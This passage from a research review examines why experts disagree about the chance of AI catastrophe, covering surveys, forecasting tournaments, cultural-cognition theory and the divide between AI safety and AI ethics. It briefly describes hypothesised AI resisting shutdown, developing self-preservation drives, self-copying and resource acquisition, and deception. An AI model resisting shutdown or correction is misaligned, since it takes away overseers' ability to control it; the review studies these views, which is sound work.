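Other surveys of specialists don't fill the gap. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, but it was about whether AI could come to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They came closest to asking about catastrophe when they asked whether AI systems with such experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them. 46% agreed and 25% disagreed, but someone could agree and still think both kinds pose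 very little danger.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophe, defined as an event that killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses. The survey data are public, but the sample is too small to detect anything but a large gender gap. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate had a margin of error of about five percentage points. If half the experts were women, the margin for the difference between men and women would be about ten points, and an unequal split would widen it. A smaller gap could therefore easily be due to chance.

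The survey's design might also hide a gap between men's and women's estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. This process could narrow any initial gap, so a fair comparison would have to start with the first round.

Even the direction of a gender gap in P(doom) is uncertain. The harms that worried female experts in Pew's survey much more than male experts were bias, data misuse and false information, all of which already occur. People can worry about these harms and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, as Gebru and Bender did in their reply to the 2023 pause letter. So women in AI could be less hopeful than men about the technology and still give a lower probability of extinction.

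## Do researchers' estimates of catastrophe follow expertise or worldview?

Pew asked AI specialists what they expect from AI overall. A few other surveys have asked specialists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and their answers differ enormously. If gaps in knowledge mainly explain the differences, the people who know most should give similar estimates. If cultural worldview explains them, specialists should divide according to their values and, under the fourth prediction, the best informed should be the most divided.

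### How far apart are the estimates?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different people different versions of a question about human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer on the main version was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

Another version asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the main question, but the median answer was higher, at 10%. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind, though nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. Even so, the wording explains less than half a percent of the variance in answers across the two versions,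 because people who read the same question disagreed so widely.

AI Impacts had also asked the main question in 2022, and the median was 5% then too. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their estimates of the chance of extinction hardly changed.

Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. Small changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but the attendees had also chosen to come.

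The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave high probabilities to a much milder event. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, was enough to count as a catastrophe. In late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The average probability was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and about 17% for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. The misalignment figure fell to 9% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same deadline.

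These experts agreed more about the typical harm than about the worst case, and they were especially divided over unprecedented risks, including misalignment. Some had nominated themselves for the study, and each rated only the risks in their own specialty, so people who worry about a risk were probably overrepresented among those who rated it.

Users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, are less alarmed. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

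| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through people's inability to control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as in the first row | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same as in the first row | None | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
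| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Mean about 3% |
| Experts on AI risk, 2025 | Over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

Some researchers may dismiss the danger because they have never come across the arguments for taking it seriously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS; 111 (about 10%) replied. They said how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

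One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals will develop many of the same sub-goals, because those sub-goals help with almost anything. A system that designs drugs and a system that trades shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system could resist human control without any hostility to people. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on this idea, but 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

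Respondents who were more familiar with the idea were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variance. With roughly 100 respondents, the true share could be from almost zero to about 17%.

Field made similar comparisons for other beliefs. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Knowing about scalable oversight also explains about 5% of the variance in this belief. Knowing about instrumental convergence explains only about 1% of the variance in whether people think future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own.

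Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if people who were already worried had gone and read the literature.

This problem is worse because Field recruited most of the safety researchers from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that supported the survey. They had presumably applied because they thought the danger was real, and anyone who works in AI safety will learn its vocabulary.

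The published averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. Those seven could have produced the whole correlation. If they knew instrumental convergence well, and familiarity had nothing to do with concern among everyone else, the correlation across the whole sample would still be roughly −0.2, given the spread of answers that Field reports.

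The survey also included an experiment that could in principle show whether reading causes concern. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a dramatic scenario had a similar effect to the magazine article. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is weak evidence about the effects of years of study.

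People with other kinds of expertise tend to worry less. Field's most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than others with ordinary machine learning. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible developments in AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and risk counted a third as much as benefit in their overall judgements, compared with half as much for the public. The link between expertise and concern therefore depends on whether expertise means knowing how AI systems work or knowing the arguments that they are dangerous.

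### "Tools" and "agents"

Field also describes two "world views" among the respondents. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are beliefs about AI rather than cultural worldviews, and Field reports nothing about respondents' attitudes to hierarchy, equality or the role of government, so the two groups are no evidence for or against Kahan's theory.

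The two clusters may not be separate camps. Field found them by looking for statements whose answers were correlated, but such correlations don't show that people fall into two types. Height and weight are also correlated, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which Field places in opposite clusters.

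It is also partly circular to explain people's lack of concern by their membership in the "tool" cluster, because one of the beliefs that define that cluster is that catastrophic risks are overstated. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes a low P(doom) to the "tool" camp and a high one to the "agent" camp, but Field's statements measured concern, not probabilities.

Average answers by occupation show more clearly where the groups disagree. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

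| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
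| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups nearly agreed about self-preservation but disagreed much more about how soon AGI would arrive and whether people could switch a dangerous system off. Opinions about timing may have changed most since the survey, because AI has advanced quickly.

Being a safety researcher explains about 18% of the variance in how much people agree that the risks are overstated, more than three times as much as familiarity with instrumental convergence. This figure is very uncertain because the sample included only seven safety researchers, and it probably reflects who goes into the job more than any effect of doing it. Academics and people in industry differed by only 0.3 points on the same question, which could be due to chance.

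### Months of argument

If sceptics were merely unfamiliar with the arguments, long discussion with worried experts should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice.

A four-month tournament in 2022 brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

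Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

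The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects dangerous AI around 2050 should see little danger before 2030. The mistake about other people's views is stronger evidence, but it does not show that the worried participants were wrong about AI.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The worried experts came through referrals from the funder, Open Philanthropy, and from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

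The two groups gave these median forecasts:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

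This study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, while the worried experts' fell by five points, though not necessarily because the sceptics had persuaded them. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after the release of the language model GPT-4.

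The sceptics in the smaller project were unworried even though they knew the case for worrying about AI. They had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried experts, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their views therefore can't be explained by unfamiliarity with that case, which some readers suspected was common among tournament participants when the institute published the tournament results in July 2023. But the institute had picked these sceptics for their strong disagreement with the other group, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade, so unfamiliarity could still explain the views of some of Field's respondents.

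### Searching for a crux

The institute also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. A crux can greatly change one person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

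Questions that would bring the two groups closer together were much harder to find. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

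The two groups mostly differed on what evidence would change their views. The worried experts cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, mattered little to either group. These answers date from spring 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that the same people may now think differently.

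Another highly informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. This might mean that participants were protecting their standing in the group, as identity-protective cognition would predict. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers to respond to good evidence, but the study could not separate the two explanations.

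### Assumptions about how the world changes

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

Modest differences on each of these points can produce a large difference in the final estimate. Suppose catastrophe requires all four to go badly. Someone who gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have gone badly, arrives at 0.67⁴, or about 20%. Someone who gives each a 19% chance arrives at about 0.13%. These results are close to the two groups' final estimates. They differ by a factor of about 150, although the two people differ by a factor of only 3.5 at each step.

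A single broad assumption could shift all four answers in the same direction. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make sudden extinction unlikely. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting.

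These differences, which Rosenberg and colleagues call differences of "worldview", are in assumptions about history and evidence. The study did not measure anyone's cultural worldview. Some of the differences may come from training. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which makes an event with no precedent look improbable.

*Why They Disagree* sorts podcast debates about AI risk into disputes over definitions, facts, causes and morals. In those terms, the two groups mostly disagreed about facts and causes. They did not disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Cultural cognition could still contribute to the disagreement, because the theory says that people's values shape what they believe about the facts. Values seem most likely to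 affect beliefs about how well society will respond, since those beliefs depend on trust in governments and companies.

### Does expertise widen the gap between worldviews?

Testing the fourth prediction requires comparing experts with other people and measuring the values of both groups. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest to this by surveying the public and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Most of the students worked in computing or another technical field, but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

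Values were related to support for AI in much the same way in both groups. Individualists tended to be more supportive, and people sceptical of technology less supportive. The fourth prediction requires these relationships to be stronger among the students. The researchers planned no test of this, and they mention one difference in the opposite direction. Egalitarian values raised support for using AI to automate work more among the public than among the students.

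Worldview may also produce less disagreement among experts than among the public, because experts' values are more alike. The students' individualism scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 0.92 for the public. If individualism had the same effect on both groups, it would produce only 63% as much variance among the students as among the public.

The same study offers a small test of whether people in computing see AI as beneficial out of self-interest. The students expected more benefit to society than the public did, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. But they were slightly less positive than the public about recommendation systems, which make the industry a lot of money. They were also younger, richer and more often male than the public, and all three traits were associated with support for AI. So motivated reasoning is possible but not needed to explain their optimism.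 The questions were about support for AI and its benefits, and values could affect those answers without affecting anyone's P(doom).

Evidence on a different speculative question suggests that expertise does little to reduce disagreement. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public how likely it was that AI systems would have subjective experience by certain dates. For 2100, the researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points and the public's 36, so the researchers disagreed with one another almost as much as laypeople did. Their overall forecasts were also similar to the public's, but they were much more opposed to restrictions. Only 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 41% of the public.

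### The values of safety researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on the politics of people in AI safety in the narrow sense. It covers about 125 people who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Respondents valued compassion highly and tradition little, but differed widely in how much they valued liberty.

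The survey of alignment researchers can't show whether politics has anything to do with who joins the field, because it had no comparison group of similar people who were not worried. The researchers' progressive politics and fear of a powerful industry are what cultural cognition would predict, but O'Shaughnessy's computing students also leaned left and were strongly in favour of AI.

Left–right politics also can't explain much of the disagreement within the field. Even if the four conservatives' estimates of the danger differed from everyone else's by a full standard deviation, being conservative would explain only about 3% of the variance. Differences among progressives, or in other values, might matter more.

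Valuing liberty is the most promising candidate. In a later forum comment, Berg reported training a statistical model to predict which alignment researchers would support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The liberty score, which resembles Kahan's individualism scale, was the most useful predictor among the personality traits and values in the model. But the best of many weak predictors may still predict little, and Berg did not say how much of the variation it explained. Support for a pause is also a poor substitute for P(doom), because someone who values liberty highly may oppose a pause while believing that the danger is great.

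These researchers also misjudged one another's views. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. In the tournament, too, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If newcomers adjust their estimates toward what they think their colleagues believe, a mistake like this could make a field more alarmed without any new evidence about AI.

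None of these surveys gave the same specialists Kahan's worldview questions, a knowledge test and a clearly defined question about the probability of catastrophe. The fourth prediction is therefore untested for P(doom), and so is the simpler idea that specialists' estimates follow their cultural worldviews. A proper test would need roughly 2,000 specialists to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in Kahan's climate survey, where the widening of the gap with skill added only about 0.3 percentage points to the explained variance. AI Impacts has already surveyed more researchers than that. To separate the effect of knowledge from selection, researchers would also have to question students before they choose a specialty and again several years later.

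## Does identity explain the split between AI safety and AI ethics?

White men in the original American surveys rated most hazards as less risky than other people did. Yet many of the best-known warnings that AI could end humanity have come from white men, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. Some of the best-known critics of these warnings are women, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who is Black. If the white male effect applied in the obvious way to the split between AI safety (in the narrow sense) and AI ethics, white men would be more prominent among the critics than among those giving the warnings.

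A few famous examples can't refute a finding about averages, but the contrast led one critic to propose that white men fear extinction because they face few other threats.

### Crawford's argument

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made this case in the 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars but were "a distraction" from the racism and sexism that developers were already building into algorithms. She described the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", and argued that the threats are already here for people who face discrimination. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) similarly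 argued that fears about the future were distracting scientists from the risks of systems already in use.

Crawford's argument resembles the vulnerability explanation of the white male effect, but on that explanation alone, affluent white men would worry less about extinction too. Her conclusion follows more easily if it is about how people rank dangers. Suppose someone who has never been treated unfairly by an algorithm rates biased decisions at 2 out of 10 and extinction at 4, while someone who has often suffered from such decisions rates biased decisions at 8 and extinction at 5. The first person will talk mostly about extinction, yet fears it less than the second. Crawford could therefore be right about why some white men talk about extinction even if the white male effect holds.

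A stronger version of her claim is that people who are safe from present harms fear future ones more. This version has less support. In the study of public anxiety about AI, women feared a revolt of the machines slightly more than men did.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) shifted the argument from demographics to ideology. They argued that the pursuit of human-level AI, and much of the fear of it, grew out of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. They traced these movements back to eugenics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that they also argued that a focus on future threats obscures the harm AI already does. This explanation is closer to cultural cognition than to the white male effect, because it is based on people's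 values. But Gebru and Torres relied on the history of ideas, which can't show how many safety researchers hold these views or whether the views caused their worry.

Defenders of work on extinction have mostly responded to the charge that it is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replied to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In expected deaths, a 1% chance of losing eight billion people equals the certain loss of 80 million. This is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but it depends on the 1% being more than a guess, and many critics dispute that it is.

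Another reply, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. That may be true of opinions, but a researcher who worries about several dangers can still spend all their working time on one.

### Who belongs to each camp?

If Crawford is right, AI ethics should attract more of the people whom biased systems harm. Acuna and Liang (2021), in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, compared the authors of 381 papers at the two main AI ethics conferences with the authors of 14,179 papers at ten leading computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020:

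| Share of authors | AI ethics conferences | Computer science conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| White | 52% | 37.2% |
| Black | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Based in the United States | 74% | 42% |
| Based in China | Under 1% | 19% |

AI ethics had more women, but it was still about two-thirds male. It also had a larger share of white authors than computer science, but its share of Black authors was not significantly larger.

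Much of the racial difference probably reflects where the authors worked. Leaving out authors based in China would raise the white share at the computer science conferences to about 46%, assuming none of them were white. The remaining gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Acuna and Liang also used a statistical model to guess gender and race from names, which often reveal little about whether an American is Black or white. The male share of authors at the ethics conferences fell by 12 percentage points in those two years alone, so the figures may be out of date.

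The people who set a field's priorities may differ from its average member. *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse's year-long study of three AI ethics conferences, reports that scholars of colour have done much to set the field's research agenda but remain underrepresented at its conferences. Crawford's description of the two camps therefore fits their most prominent figures better than their membership.

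Less demographic information is available about AI safety. In one survey of effective altruists, 69% of respondents were men and 26% were women, but many effective altruists do not work on AI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field employs the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Berg and colleagues surveyed 125 people, which could be informative in a field this small if they were a random sample, but they were volunteers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed both camps in *Studying People to Study AI* and reported participants' regions, education and employers but not their gender or race.

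### What a male majority shows

Even perfect data on the people who fear catastrophe would not show whether men are more likely than women to fear it. Consider a hypothetical field of 8,500 men and 1,500 women. If 10% of the men and 15% of the women feared catastrophe, 850 men and 225 women would be worried. Men would make up 79% of the worried people, even though women were one and a half times as likely as men to be worried.

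Worried women would equal worried men in number only if 57% of the women were worried, nearly six times the rate among men. A male majority among the worried therefore mostly reflects who works in the field. A better test is to compare the worried people with everyone else. In this example, men make up 86% of the people who are not worried, so the worried group is less male.

This argument works less well for race. Only 32% of the American AI experts in Pew's survey were white, as were an estimated 37% of the authors at the computer science conferences. If white people and others were equally likely to issue famous warnings, most of those warnings would come from people who are not white. But famous people are not a random sample of AI researchers. English-language media may pay more attention to people with senior posts in Western countries, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky came to the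 subject through a career in machine learning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to sample people who have warned of extinction, whether or not they are famous.

### Two bodies of research

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own camp. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of safety and ethics keywords to classify each paper and its authors, then mapped who had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a camp. The camps were similar in size, so random pairing would have put only about half within a camp.

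This overstates the separation, because some of it follows from how the researchers classified people. Two people who write a safety paper together both gain safety keywords from it, which makes them more likely to be classified in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not remove the problem.

Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists, so many authors don't belong exclusively to either camp. Someone who has used only safety terms can't share a paper with someone who has used only ethics terms, so every collaboration across the divide must involve one of these mixed authors. The published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the researchers assigned each mixed author to one side. The 83.1% would then describe people who lean the same way, including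 many who work on both subjects. The mixed label may not mean much either, since the safety list included ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation".

Other results from the same study suggest a narrower gap. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. It was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

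The study's abstract also attributes more than 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect this network, and they would do so even if the split between safety and ethics did not exist.

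Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two camps write about, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of research labs and individual researchers. Terms such as racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) appeared almost only in the safety papers. Both camps worked on malicious use, weak governance, unreliable tests of AI and ways to explain how AI systems reach their outputs.

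The two fields often approached these shared subjects differently. An ethics researcher might ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher might look inside a model for signs of deception.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to help rate how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. They classified 95.4% of papers as doing little of either. This doesn't necessarily show hostility, because a paper on a language model's internal circuits has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Only 32 papers openly confronted the other field, 26 of them from AI ethics. The public quarrel therefore rarely appears in research papers, although the study did not cover social media or the online forums where much of AI safety's debate takes place.

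### Training, institutions and funding

People may end up in AI safety or AI ethics because of what they studied, where they work or who pays them, regardless of their race or gender. Roytburg and Miller attribute the split to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments.

The best evidence on researchers' training comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Their technical group included people who work on alignment and interpretability, and their sociotechnical group included social scientists and people who study fairness. Participants rated how useful various methods would be for dealing with four AI risks. For serious, current risks, the sociotechnical group rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale, and the technical group's preference was about 0.32 points smaller. Technical researchers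 also collaborated less with other disciplines.

Some of them distrusted interviews and other qualitative methods, which they knew less well. Roytburg and Miller describe the opposite complaint, that ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to change in a system. Both complaints are about what counts as useful evidence or advice, and people learn much of that during their training.

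Gender can still affect which training people choose. Among 719 applicants to a programme for new safety researchers, interest in the inner workings of models skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. This may be because men are more common in software engineering and physics, and women are more common in the humanities.

Identity can also affect which work people feel able to do. A woman in a highly theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies involving people because her colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research". Many choices like hers could give AI safety and AI ethics different proportions of women even if men and women perceived risk identically.

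Gender is a weak predictor of which camp someone belongs to. If the camps were equally large, with AI ethics 67.6% male and AI safety 78.8% male, like the computer science conferences, gender would explain about 1.6% of the variance in camp membership. If AI safety were 90% male, gender would explain about 7.5%. This report gives no comparable estimate for training because people partly define the camps by their methods, so training would look like a strong cause almost by definition.

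Funding is harder to assess. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that private funding, lobbying or geopolitics may be the main cause of open confrontation, but did not study these factors. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" at a conference meant to unite the fields. Funding could draw people into safety who would otherwise have studied bias, or it could go to people who were already interested in safety. Tracking researchers' topics before and after a large funding programme opens or closes would help to distinguish these explanations.

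Researchers' identity as members of a camp could also matter. A safety researcher who accepted a critic's argument, or an ethics researcher who took the risk of extinction seriously, might lose standing among colleagues. Identity-protective cognition would predict this, and it could happen regardless of a person's race or gender. But low engagement between the two fields is only weak evidence for it, since specialists in most fields ignore papers from other fields.

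### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Crawford's claim about distraction is easier to test than her claim about white men. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

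The table shows how much reading about extinction changed the average rating compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
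| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six results in the last three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. The only significant result, from Study 1, suggests that people who read about extinction became more concerned about present harms too. The one negative result, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

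Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy, communications and policy, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They argue that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health.

These results are good evidence against a simple trade-off in public concern. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines, while Crawford and Calo were worried about researchers being distracted. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a grant, a career or a day of parliamentary time spent on one is not available for the other.

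In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 2,959 papers used only ethics terms and 2,874 used only safety terms, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. Neither study shows whether ethics would have received more money or attention without the rise of AI safety.

### How much risk, or which risks?

The white male effect could explain the split directly only if one camp saw more danger than the other.

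Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate the overall risk, combining likelihood and severity, of four scenarios. Participants rated biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction through misaligned AI, as riskier than the loss of programming skills and the decline of minority languages. The technical, sociotechnical and governance groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the four.

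This study is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is limited. With about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers recruited mainly through the conference meant to unite the fields, and people who dismiss the other side's concerns are less likely to attend it. And 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area.

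Published papers also contain little open disagreement about the size of the risks. In the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 instances of a paper addressing a particular risk or safeguard. The papers endorsed it in 71% of instances, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and disputed it in 1.4%. A language model did this coding, and the researchers did not check it against independent human judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

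Some critics in AI ethics think that safety researchers exaggerate the danger. A 2022 paper cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems in use often lack. More capable systems could settle this disagreement about how much risk there is. Other critics object that working on extinction first makes people who already suffer discrimination wait for help, and they could still object even if they accepted a high probability of extinction.

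For most researchers, the available evidence suggests that the camps differ more over which risks to work on, and how to study them, than over how much risk AI poses. The white male effect does not explain how people choose between two dangers when they take both seriously. Crawford's argument tries to explain this, but testing it properly would require asking people in both camps to rate and rank the same harms and to report their own experience of discrimination.

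## Do worldviews divide policymakers over AI danger?

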